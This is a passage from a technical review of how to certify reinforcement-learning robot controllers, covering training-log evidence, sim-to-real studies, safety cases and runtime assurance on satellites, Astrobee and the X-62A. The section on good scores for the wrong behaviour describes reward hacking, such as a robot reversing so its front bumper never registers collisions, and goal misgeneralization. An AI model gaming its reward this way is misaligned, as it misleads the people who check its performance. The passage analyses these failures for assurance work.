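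The aim was to find out whether an auditor can tell from a training log what a policy has learned. Liu's method turns the log into rules. It divides the range of each state variable into four bins, which gives 256 boxes for CartPole, the same ones for every policy. If the log shows a policy taking one action at least eight times in a box, and in at least 70% of its visits there, that becomes a rule, such as "in this box, push left". The overlap between two policies is the number of rules they share divided by the total number of distinct rules across both.

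The overlap averaged 0.56 across all 28 pairs of CartPole policies. For one pair, with an overlap of 0.58, Liu also compared the finished policies' behaviour. The two policies had rules for 77 of the same boxes and agreed on the action in every one. But on 10,000 fresh states, half from each policy's own runs, they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

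The two policies kept the cart and pole in different states, and neither had learned much about how to act in the other's. In 5,000 states from the second policy's runs, the first pushed in one direction 4,994 times. In 5,000 states from the first policy's runs, the second pushed in the opposite direction every time. The boxes are also coarse. Each rule describes a whole box, but the policy responds to the exact state inside it, and Liu accepts that this may explain part of the result.

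The 51.4% supports only a limited conclusion because it comes from a single pair of policies that were not equally good. One balanced the pole for all 500 steps and the other averaged 131, so there was little reason to expect them to act alike. The comparison does show that a description drawn from the training logs made the two look similar even though one of them drops the pole.

Another of Liu's results is more useful to a certifier, because a maker might choose which policy to ship by its training score. The CartPole policy with the highest average reward in training ranked sixth of eight when tested on 100 fresh episodes. It scored 164, while four of the others scored a perfect 500.

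Part of the reason may be that the policies act partly at random in training, and Liu switched this randomness off for the test. On Acrobot, the policies did much worse without it. The best single policy averaged −332 with the randomness on, while all eight scored −500 with it off. As with constrained training, a curve measured with the randomness on may describe a different policy from the one the robot runs.

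Liu's broader argument is that "auditability" covers six properties, and that a system can pass some and fail others.

| Property | What Liu checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and replays exactly | Passed on both problems |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log restores the original | Passed on both |
| Rule coverage | How often the extracted rules apply in new episodes | 98.3% of steps on CartPole, 95.7% on Acrobot |
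| Behavioural agreement | Whether two policies act alike in fresh states | 51.4% for one CartPole pair |
| Composition quality | How well a controller built from all eight sets of rules performs | 206 out of 500 on CartPole, −443 on Acrobot |
| Value-model reliability | Whether networks that predict future reward choose good actions | Failed on both, with scores of 9 and −500 |

An auditor who stopped after the third row would have reported an almost complete success.

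### Different seeds, equal scores

Henderson, Islam and colleagues had already shown that seeds matter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018). They trained ten policies for a simulated running robot with identical settings but different seeds, split them into two groups of five, and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averages differed so much that a reader could have taken them for results from two different algorithms.

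Later work has found the same thing on hardware. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) reports tests of three training methods, with three seeds each, on a physical humanoid walking on soft ground with extra weight on its body. Policies trained by the common method of randomising the simulator's physics collapsed with every seed. A second method gave erratic results that varied from seed to seed, and the method proposed in the paper tracked the commanded speed steadily with all three. One good policy is therefore fair evidence about the next for some training methods but weak evidence for others, and three seeds are barely enough to tell which is true of a given method.

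In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to insert a peg, screw on a table leg and fit a drawer. With some seeds, the policy learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again at a better angle. This works in simulation but tends to fail on the real arm, because it needs precise timing and a gripper that behaves exactly as modelled. The success rate in simulation does not show whether a policy relies on this method. Yin and colleagues therefore add random noise to each policy's actions in simulation and keep the seed whose policy performs best. They report that performance under this noise correlates well with performance on the real arm. The test takes almost no extra work, and a certifier could reasonably ask for it.

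D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different functions that score equally well on the usual test. In one of their experiments, fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs but varied far more on pixelated ones. Nobody could have used the ordinary test to choose which of the fifty to use where images are poor.

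The arm experiments include a robotic example of this. The policy that runs on the real arm works from camera images and learns by copying the original policy, which needs exact object positions. Yin and colleagues found that training on 10,000 and 80,000 recorded runs gave similar success in simulation, but the policy trained on 80,000 transferred significantly better to the real arm. The number of runs in the training record therefore distinguished two policies with similar simulated scores.

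**Equal training reward.** Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, come closest to directly testing whether training evidence predicts later behaviour. They trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in one simulator and selected 13 saved after the reward had levelled off, when all of them were ready to deploy by the usual standard. They then ran each policy on the real robot as it stepped in place, ranked the policies by the reward earned, and compared this ranking with several predictions.

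For the comparison they used Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s places in two rankings of $n$ policies without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking by training reward had a negative correlation with the ranking on the robot. Testing each policy in a second simulator did slightly better, but the correlation stayed below 0.25. For two unrelated rankings of 13 policies, the standard deviation of $\rho$ is 0.29, so neither prediction was distinguishable from guessing.

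Low correlations are partly expected here, because all 13 had reached the plateau and may have differed little. But a maker has to choose among such candidates at the end of training, and the reward curve did not help with that choice.

Khor and Weng propose ranking policies by a pessimistic score instead. They take the states recorded in simulation and compute the lowest average reward that any reweighting of them could give, within a limit on the KL divergence between the original and reweighted states. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.55, but they tried several limits and chose the best by comparison with the real ranking, so the figure overstates how well the method works. They also try to prove that the pessimistic score is never a worse guide, but they assume that the reweighting reduces the spread of the scores. This is false for rare failures. If a robot fails in 1% of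 states, giving those states more weight increases the spread. They then show that an upper limit on the error falls and conclude that the error itself falls, which does not follow.

In a second test, five policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulated ranking matched the real one perfectly under one reward function, but the correlation was −0.3 under another that counted only stability. The robot and the policies were the same in both cases, so whether simulation predicted reality depended on which aspect of the behaviour was scored.

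### Good scores for the wrong behaviour

Reward hacking is when a policy earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose the delivery robot has a contact switch on its front bumper, and the training code subtracts 10 from the reward whenever that switch closes. The policy learns to reverse through narrow aisles and push boxes aside with the robot's back. The reward rises, the robot reaches its goal in 99% of episodes, faster than before, and the recorded collision count falls to zero.

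A separate curve for safety violations does not help, because the penalty and the curve both depend on the same switch. Training for more episodes does not help either. If the maker had trained with twenty seeds, this run would look like the best of them. Somebody has to watch the robot or measure contacts without relying on the switch.

Wan and colleagues see a general pattern of this kind in the checks they survey. The fewer resources a check needs and the more often it is run, the less a high score shows about the task. Ibarz and colleagues had a related problem with robot arms that planned their actions using a learned model. The planner exploited errors in the model and the reward function, which made the arms' performance inconsistent. The dropped peg is a borderline case because the policy does insert the peg in simulation, so the reward is correct, but the method depends on details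 that the simulator models incorrectly.

A policy can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a video game where it earned reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, skilfully avoiding obstacles. The agent had earned full reward in training, but it would have done so whether it had learned to get the coin or to go right. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin.

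Robot benchmarks have similar coincidences. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) cites recent studies of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which an arm follows written instructions. One study replaced each instruction with a number identifying the task and nearly matched the best published results. A high score on LIBERO is therefore poor evidence that a policy understands its instructions. Other studies found that policies with success rates above 90% on LIBERO fell below 30%, or even to zero, after modest changes to the scene.

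For the delivery robot, the coincidence might be that every goal in the simulator lies against a wall. A policy that heads for the nearest wall in roughly the right direction would do well in the simulator but fail when a customer puts a drop-off point in the middle of the floor.

### How well simulated scores predict physical ones

In the last two years, several groups have run the same policies in simulation and on real robots to see how closely the results agree. Hickok built a detailed simulation of a cheap robot arm and a table of household objects, and ran five controllers on 45 matched layouts. One controller is a language model that writes code and uses another of the five, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. The learned policies were trained on simulated demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

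| Controller | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The five controllers rank in the same order in both columns. Hickok treats this as evidence that simulation ranks policies correctly. It is some evidence, since the orders would match by chance only once in 120 times. But the last two controllers differ by only one success on the real arm, eight against seven.

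The simulated success rates themselves are much less accurate, overstating real success by 9 to 31 percentage points depending on the controller. A certifier who required success in half of all attempts would have passed GR00T N1.7, which succeeded in 56% of simulated attempts but only 24% of real ones. For individual layouts, the simulated and real outcomes agreed 56% to 91% of the time, again depending on the controller.

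Hickok's suggestion to read simulated success as an upper bound on real success may be sensible for this simulator, but other studies have found simulated success to be too low. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies on two tasks. Simulation again ranked them correctly, but simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low. In *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies that stacked dishes successfully in every real trial scored 34% and 64% in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real success across the three policies on that task was still 0.88, because correlation is unaffected by a constant error or a change of scale. A certifier who sees a high correlation in a technical file should therefore also ask for the simulated and real success rates.

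Simulators do not always rank policies in the right order either. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports the broadest comparison, with five policies, nine tasks, three simulators and 1,115 real trials. The researchers varied the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change.

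| What changed | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wording | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Unseen objects | Not available | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed but no better than chance when the appearance changed. SIMPLER came last, although its developers had earlier reported a strong correlation with real results, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes. Validating a simulator with one group's robot and policies therefore does not validate it for other groups' robots and policies. Each entry in the table is uncertain because there were only five policies.

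The simulators also differed in which changes hurt performance most. On the real robot, unseen objects had the largest effect. In VLA-Arena, layout changes did, and unseen objects were a fairly minor problem. Anyone who used VLA-Arena to plan a limited number of physical trials would have prioritized layout changes over unseen objects. In REALM, the most and least harmful kinds of change were the same as on the real robot. After the researchers gave the policies a little extra training in REALM, its average correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875.

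Simulation can also help a maker choose among snapshots from one run. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy for packing toys performed best after 5,000 training iterations and much worse after 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. This result looks more encouraging than the humanoid study's, perhaps because the policy had changed a lot between snapshots. The 13 walking policies were all on the plateau, where differences are probably smaller and harder to predict. For policies that learn from demonstrations, the training curve itself is of little use. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) calls training and test losses "unindicative of policy success".

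Most of this evidence concerns robot arms that learned from demonstrations. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) notes that few comparable methods exist for walking robots, which are most often trained with reinforcement learning. The results may well be worse for these robots, because reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors. A policy trained to copy a person is less likely to learn such behaviour.

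None of these studies is nearly precise enough for safety requirements. The delivery robot is allowed at most one collision in 10,000 missions, or 0.01%, while the smallest error in the comparison of five controllers was 9 percentage points. The studies measure task success, and nobody has yet shown that a simulator that ranks policies correctly by success also ranks them correctly by how often they hurt someone.

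### What the training record still tells an inspector

An inspector can use a training record to decide what to test even when the record is a poor forecast, as with the wet loading bay that the simulator never covered. The peg task has a real example of such a gap. The block with the hole could not move in simulation, but on a real table it might shift and make the attempt fail, so Yin and colleagues fixed it down with adhesive strips. They also left out of the success rate any attempt in which the arm tore it loose. An inspector who read the simulator settings would immediately ask what happens when the block moves, a question that the success rate alone would give no reason to raise. The researchers also had not specifically varied processing time in training. The policy normally takes about 5 milliseconds to compute an action, and when they slowed this to 60, the arm became jittery and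 performance fell sharply.

A gap in training doesn't always lead to failure. For the drawer task, the same researchers put a bracket on the table. The simulator had not included the bracket, but it had little effect on the policy's behaviour.

The record can also reveal a flawed reward before the robot has moved. The reversing delivery robot would pass every check of its logged numbers, but an engineer who reads the reward code can see that only the front switch counts as a collision and guess how a policy might exploit that. This works when the flaw is visible in a few lines of code, but it is much harder if the reward comes from another neural network.

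The record helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Hickok attributed much of the poor real performance at putting objects into a bin to the real plastic bin, which is far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Someone who had only the real trials might have blamed the cameras or the grasp. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has trouble opening a drawer. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation from the logs, and the simulated robot approaches in the same way but opens the drawer easily. This suggests that the problem is the drawer's physics, perhaps its friction, rather than the robot's choice of approach.

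Liu's poor result on Acrobot also had a cause of this kind. The rules came from actions the policies had taken in training, with randomness on, but the assembled controller ran without it, a mismatch nobody could have found by watching the pendulum. When Liu rebuilt the rules from the actions the policies would choose without randomness, the average score rose from −443 to −142 with the same eight policies and test episodes.

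### Access beyond querying

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine and use the network's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

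They argue against relying on black-box access mainly because it reveals only the failures auditors happen to trigger. An auditor who has the weights can compute which small change to an input would worsen the output most, and use that to find a failure. For the delivery robot, this could mean searching for the combination of 48 readings at which the policy drives fastest towards a nearby obstacle. A thousand random missions might never produce that combination. The proofs in the previous section need the weights for the same reason. Information about training then helps auditors trace a failure to its source and choose better tests.

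Developers object that this exposes trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the developer's premises or through controlled interfaces, under confidentiality rules like those for auditors in other industries. A notified body could examine a robot controller's weights and its training record under the same kind of agreement.

A stronger objection is that more access can produce unwarranted confidence. Liu's rule sets required full access to the training logs, yet they made a policy that drops the pole look much like one that never does. Weights and training logs also contain no information about the customer's floor. Auditors gain most from access beyond querying when they use it to design tests that the policy might fail, and least when they rely on the documents instead of those tests. Even thorough tests can miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances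 nobody thought to try, so knowing where a policy came from also matters.

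## Case reports: a full safety case and controllers in the field

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The certifier has to judge whether the records, tests and proofs in it are together good enough. Few safety cases are public, which Sivakumar (2024) attributes to secrecy and cost in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*. A safety case can reveal a system's design to competitors or attackers, and one published example, for software that detects pedestrians, took about two years. The learned controllers that have reached orbit relied less on safety cases than on a conventional system ready to take over.

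### The delivery vehicle, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component while the component is in development. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for networks that learn from fixed sets of labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and tried it on their simulated delivery vehicle. Each of its six stages ends with a diagram that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions.

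1. **Scoping.** The team describes the vehicle and its surroundings and decides which safety requirements the policy has to meet. A HAZOP, a structured search for ways in which operation could depart from the designers' intentions, found that about 20 time steps or more in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter partly because somebody has to go and retrieve the damaged vehicle.
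2. **Requirements.** For a camera system, this stage turns "identify pedestrians" into something measurable, such as how tightly a box must fit around each person. The policy controls the whole vehicle, so the team could keep its three requirements as they were. It noted that avoiding the zones and the obstacle would compete with reaching the goal.
3. **Data management.** There is no fixed data set, so the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent group writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.
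4. **Learning.** The developers train one or more policies, log their design choices and pick the best policy using the internal tests.
5. **Verification.** The independent group runs its own tests and, where possible, uses formal methods.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy inside the complete system and logs its errors.

In its first stage, AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements it receives are correct, and leaves the proof of that to the safety case for the whole system. If 15 time steps in an unsafe zone already spoiled the goods, the vehicle would be unsafe even if every later stage went perfectly.

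In the third stage, Imrie and colleagues state that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. They can claim this because their example has no physical vehicle. For a real robot, supporting the same claim would take up a large part of the safety case.

The results of stages 4 and 5 were as follows.

| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials near the obstacle | Verifiers' model |
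|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| At most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average | 17.52 on average |
| Collides in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Because of the two failures near the obstacle, the team advised returning to stage 3 and never carried out stage 6. The procedure worked as intended here, since testers using a plan the developers hadn't seen found a weakness in a policy that had passed the developers' own tests.

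### Checking the vehicle's numbers

A certifier would not accept the passing results either. The vehicle reached the goal in 602 of 1,000 trials, but the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true rate could well be 58%. It would have needed 626 successes to show a rate of at least 60% with 95% confidence. If the true rate is 60.4%, the model's estimate, confirming that it is above 60% would take about 40,000 trials, so improving the policy would be much quicker.

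The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain. With 250 trials, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and a vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would do at least this badly about one time in four. The longer time in unsafe zones is probably better evidence of a problem, although the published averages have no measure of spread. The requirement also doesn't specify whether the 60% must hold from every starting position or only on average. Someone has to decide this before the tests, because the verdict on this policy depends on it.

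The second requirement limits each mission, but the tests report averages. If the vehicle spent no time in unsafe zones in half the missions and 32 steps there in the other half, the average would be 16, but half the missions would break the limit. An average of 15.94 guarantees only that no more than 76% of missions reach 21 steps. Collisions also make the average look better than it should, because they end the mission before the vehicle can spend more time in a zone. The developers recorded this time for every mission, so they could have counted the missions that went over 20 steps.

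The collision requirement has better support. The verifiers saw 27 collisions in 500 random trials, which puts the true rate below about 7.4% with 95% confidence. Near the obstacle, they saw 19 collisions in 250 trials, which is consistent with a rate of up to 11%. The developers' figure of 7.56% is odd because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials. It may be a misprint, or the number of trials may have been different, which could be checked in the log.

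The three requirements do not make clear how often the vehicle is left stranded. A trial ends when the vehicle arrives, collides or runs out of energy, so the developers' figures imply that about 32% of missions ended with a stranded vehicle. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 units of energy on average, which suggests that the vehicle gets stuck on the missions it fails to complete. In a busy warehouse, a vehicle that stops in the aisle on about every third trip would itself be a hazard.

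The results in the last column of the table are estimates, not proofs. The verifiers described the state at each moment of a mission by a status label, the remaining energy, and the distances to the obstacle and to an unsafe zone. They ran 5,000 simulated trials to estimate the probability of moving from each state to the next, and a program called PRISM calculated the results from those probabilities. PRISM's arithmetic is exact, but the estimated probabilities come from the same simulator as the other tests. The state also leaves out the distance to the goal, which must strongly influence whether the vehicle arrives.

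The labels are also wrong, at least in print. In the description of the model, label 2 means a collision and label 3 means arrival. The checked properties require label 2 in at least 60% of missions and label 3 in at most 10%, so a vehicle that usually crashes and rarely arrives would satisfy them as printed. The computed results agree with the ordinary trials, so the program probably used the labels correctly. A certifier would have to check the code to be sure, as with the misplaced minus sign in the reward formula.

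### A safety case written after training

Sivakumar wrote a safety case for a policy that other researchers had already trained. The policy drives a QCar, a scale-model car made by Quanser, across an indoor junction with no traffic lights and up to three other cars. Because training was finished, Sivakumar used only the first, second and last stages of AMLAS. The case names the training algorithm but contains no argument about data, learning or verification, which the skipped stages would have produced.

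One requirement is that the car avoid collisions at least 96% of the time. The evidence is four scenarios from the original researchers' paper in which all the cars crossed safely. Sivakumar uses them to support both the requirements and the claim that the deployed car meets them. If each scenario counts as a single run, four successes show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 47%. Showing 96% with the same confidence takes 74 runs without a collision. A requirement written after the tests can also be fitted to their results, so a certifier would ask where the 96% came from.

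Another requirement forbids the car from crossing first if its driving strategy is less advanced than those of the other cars. But the car has no information about their strategies, so it cannot comply. An engineer who wrote the requirements before training would have had a better chance of noticing this problem, and could still have changed the sensors or the requirement.

### The US qualification process

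*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) outlines seven steps from requirements to use, developed with US Army funding. Its main addition to the York method is a way of searching for hazards, which *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. This search is based on STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control and not just of parts. For each control action, an analyst asks whether harm could follow if the action is missing, comes in the wrong situation, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. A policy has no separate obstacle-avoidance part whose actions an analyst could list, so the researchers divide the mission into phases and test the policy in each.

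The example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 25 cm from obstacles. It flew past a tree 20 times in each wind condition. It succeeded every time in still air and in a light breeze, in 95% of flights when the wind was 4.5 metres per second, in 55% at 9 and in 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of flights.

The two accounts disagree about the flights in still air. The 2025 slides report that the drone kept its distance from the tree, while the 2026 paper reports that it came too close, though without crashing. The paper therefore counts these flights as 100% successful even though the drone broke the only numerical limit on separation. It concludes that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, including winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion is hard to accept,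 since the drone broke the limit even in still air. The 19 successes out of 20 at 4.5 metres per second are also compatible with a true success rate of only 78%.

According to the slides, adding wind to the training raised the 55% to 95%. This is a good use of a hazard analysis, because the tests showed what the training had lacked. But the retrained policy is a new policy, so its maker would have to repeat the tests in still air and measure the distance to the tree again.

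Questionnaires take less work than a full safety case. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) put questions to developers instead of asking them to defend claims, because a safety case can encourage people to confirm what they already believe. Three specialists answered the questions for small drones and ground vehicles. One had no complete answer to whether the system could detect situations outside its training and assumed that the drone already carried some kind of detector, but the entry was still ticked. Such questions are useful for finding gaps, but a certifier should read the answers instead of relying on the ticks.

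### Runtime assurance

These methods all assess how well the policy behaves. Runtime assurance is an architecture that makes safety depend less on that behavior. It combines the learned policy with a conventional backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. *Simplex-Drive*, a framework for self-driving cars described in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, is a typical example. Its learned controller is unverified, but its backup has a safety proof and its switching unit is verified. The certifier examines the backup and the switching unit, and can assume the policy might do anything. A safety filter is a variant that corrects the policy's actions instead of replacing the policy.

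The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give an exact condition. Let $h(x)\ge0$ mark the states within the robot's limits, and let $h_b(x)\ge0$ mark a smaller set in which the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If $\varphi(t,x)$ is the state that the backup would reach from $x$ after $t$ seconds, the robot is still in a recoverable state as long as

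$$\min\Bigl\{h_b\bigl(\varphi(T,x)\bigr),\ \min_{0\le t\le T}h\bigl(\varphi(t,x)\bigr)\Bigr\}\ge0.$$

In other words, the backup would stay within the limits for $T$ seconds and end in a permanently safe state. For the delivery robot, the backup is the brake, and the permanently safe states are those in which the robot is standing still.

This division of labour can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the policy does something dangerous in one mission in 100, and the monitor and backup together fail to deal with it one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the robot collides once in 10,000 missions, the maximum allowed. Confirming each of the two rates takes about 300 trials without a failure, whereas showing that the policy alone meets the limit would take about 30,000 missions without a collision. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this, noting that conventional redundancy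 may reduce what must be shown about the learned component.

The safety argument holds only if the policy and the guard fail independently. If both use the same laser scanner, neither can detect a chair leg that falls between two beams. Suppose half of the policy's dangerous moves involve obstacles the scanner misses. The guard then fails to stop at least half of the dangerous moves, and the robot collides about once in 200 missions, fifty times the limit. The guard's 300 successful trials would not reveal this problem if the testers used only obstacles that the scanner can detect.

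Runtime assurance also needs a safe state that the backup can reach. In their outline of a safety argument for reinforcement learning, Bragg and Habli require that a system that cannot safely adapt its behaviour be able to move safely into a fail-safe state, and that this state itself be safe. Some robots can meet this requirement far more easily than others.

### InnoCube, a satellite that can safely do nothing

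InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. It turns by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to command these wheels and tested it in orbit on 30 October 2025, which they describe as the first success of its kind. The policy turned the satellite toward the commanded direction and settled within one degree of it after 114 seconds. That measurement came from the satellite's own gyroscopes, because the satellite has no accurate way to determine its absolute direction.

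The team trained the policy entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% and adding sensor noise based on measurements from a twin of the satellite's hardware in a vacuum chamber. The real wheels behaved in ways that the simulator did not include. Some took up to 20 seconds to respond after they were switched on, and at low speeds they sometimes did not respond to commands. The policy still worked, but more slowly than in simulation. In a series of seven turns in orbit in December, it took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, while the simulated turns imply about 40 seconds or less.

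The team could take this risk because a separate program, the Safety Cage, would switch the policy off if the satellite's measurements exceeded a fixed limit. The main concern was rapid spinning, which could strain the antennas and disrupt communication and power, so the program limited the wheels' speed and torque and capped the satellite's rotation at 20 degrees per second about each axis. Unsupervised experiments also ended after 15 minutes.

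The published figures allow a rough check of these limits. If the satellite starts at rest with its wheels stopped, a wheel at its limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute turns it at about 12 degrees per second. On the third axis, the satellite's long axis, the lower limit of 700 revolutions per minute still allows about 24 degrees per second, so the satellite also needs the direct limit on rotation there.

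The first policy to fly was trained without any limit on rotation. The team later trained it for a further billion time steps with the new limits in the simulation. A certifier who relied on training evidence would have required that training before the first flight. The order mattered little here because a bad policy would have made the team lose an experiment, but probably not the satellite. InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and gains more energy than it uses even while tumbling. After a shutdown, it can drift with its wheels off until an operator has time to look at it.

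Würzburg trained the policy and helped build the satellite, so the people who accepted the risk were close to those who produced the evidence. That is reasonable for a university's own spacecraft, but it gives little indication of what an outside certifier would have accepted.

### Astrobee, with a conventional controller standing by

NASA's Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm wide, that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. The US Naval Research Laboratory trained a policy to replace the part of its software that calculates force and torque. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, report the policy's flight on 27 May 2025. NASA checks all changes to the robot's software on the ground before they fly, so the evidence for the policy had to satisfy NASA as well as the developers.

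The policy first had to work in NASA's own simulator, which runs the same control software as the robot. It then controlled an identical Astrobee that floats on a cushion of air over a granite table in California. This test showed that the policy ran on the robot's computer and could move the robot to a target. But a robot on the table can only slide in two directions and turn about one axis, so the other three kinds of motion had no physical test before the flight.

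In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) moved 10,000 simulated robots to random targets and repeated the test with ten random seeds. The policy that later flew came within 10 cm and 20 degrees of the target in about 92% of cases, which is not especially high. It had trained on 22 levels of increasing difficulty, with larger movements and more variation in the robot's mass at higher levels. A policy trained on the full range of movements from the start succeeded in less than 10% of cases. A technical file that listed only the algorithm, network and reward would have had the same entry for both policies.

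On the station, the policy completed an undocking, two rotations and a straight movement, then failed its first attempt to dock. When the robot's software detected that the position error had exceeded a preset threshold, it automatically returned control to NASA's usual controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. The eight manoeuvres took about seven minutes in total. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that the policy was less accurate than the controller it replaced.

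This is a clear example of runtime assurance in use, and the backup mattered more than the 92%. It also shows the danger of a policy and its safeguards sharing information. The researchers suspect that the docking failed because the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. The error check and NASA's controller both depend on that estimate. They worked this time, but a larger or more gradual error could have made the policy, the check and the backup fail together.

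### The X-62A, with a pilot on board

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Three studies cover different parts of the case for letting a neural network fly it under runtime assurance.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the hazards of a planned flight in which a neural network would steer one aircraft in formation with another. The X-62A was one of the aircraft considered. Runtime assurance would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over at any moment. The plan confined the test to a military range and required every scenario to be simulated beforehand. If anything unforeseen happened, the pilots would take control and end the test. The plan therefore relied on the safety pilot as the final backup, and the flight would partly test the runtime assurance system itself.

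*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network in control of a simulated X-62A, using a model of the aircraft derived from flight data. The network flew towards another aircraft, and the runtime assurance system had to steer it away.

The flight tests used a human pilot in place of the network. Singletary and colleagues installed their system, Guardrails, on the real aircraft and carried out 14 tests in five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. When the aircraft nears an acceleration limit, an altitude limit or the edge of a permitted area, Guardrails gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The pilot tried to break these limits, and Guardrails prevented it every time.

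A hostile pilot is quite a good substitute for an untrusted policy because the system's guarantee does not depend on who gives the commands. But a network might send rapidly changing commands that no human would produce, and the aircraft might respond to them differently from the model. Fourteen successes are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. The tests provide useful evidence that the guard works on a real jet, but no evidence about any learned controller.

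### Robots that fall when they stop

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, but its backup controller can keep it safe by flying level. Four-legged robots are easier to make safe, because most of them can lower themselves to the ground and switch off. A humanoid has no equivalent safe state, because it falls without power and needs a working balance controller even to stand still.

There is also very little time. If the robot is modelled as a mass balanced 0.9 metres above its feet, an uncorrected lean of 2 degrees grows to 20 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. Within that time, the monitor has to recognise the failure and the backup has to catch the robot, perhaps in the middle of a step.

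Engineers could use a conventional balance controller as the backup. To certify it, they would have to show that it can recover from every state in which the monitor might hand over control. If the learned policy walks faster or over rougher ground than the conventional controller can manage, the backup will be unable to recover from some of those states. The monitor would then have to hand over control earlier, and the robot would lose much of the agility that was the reason for training a policy.

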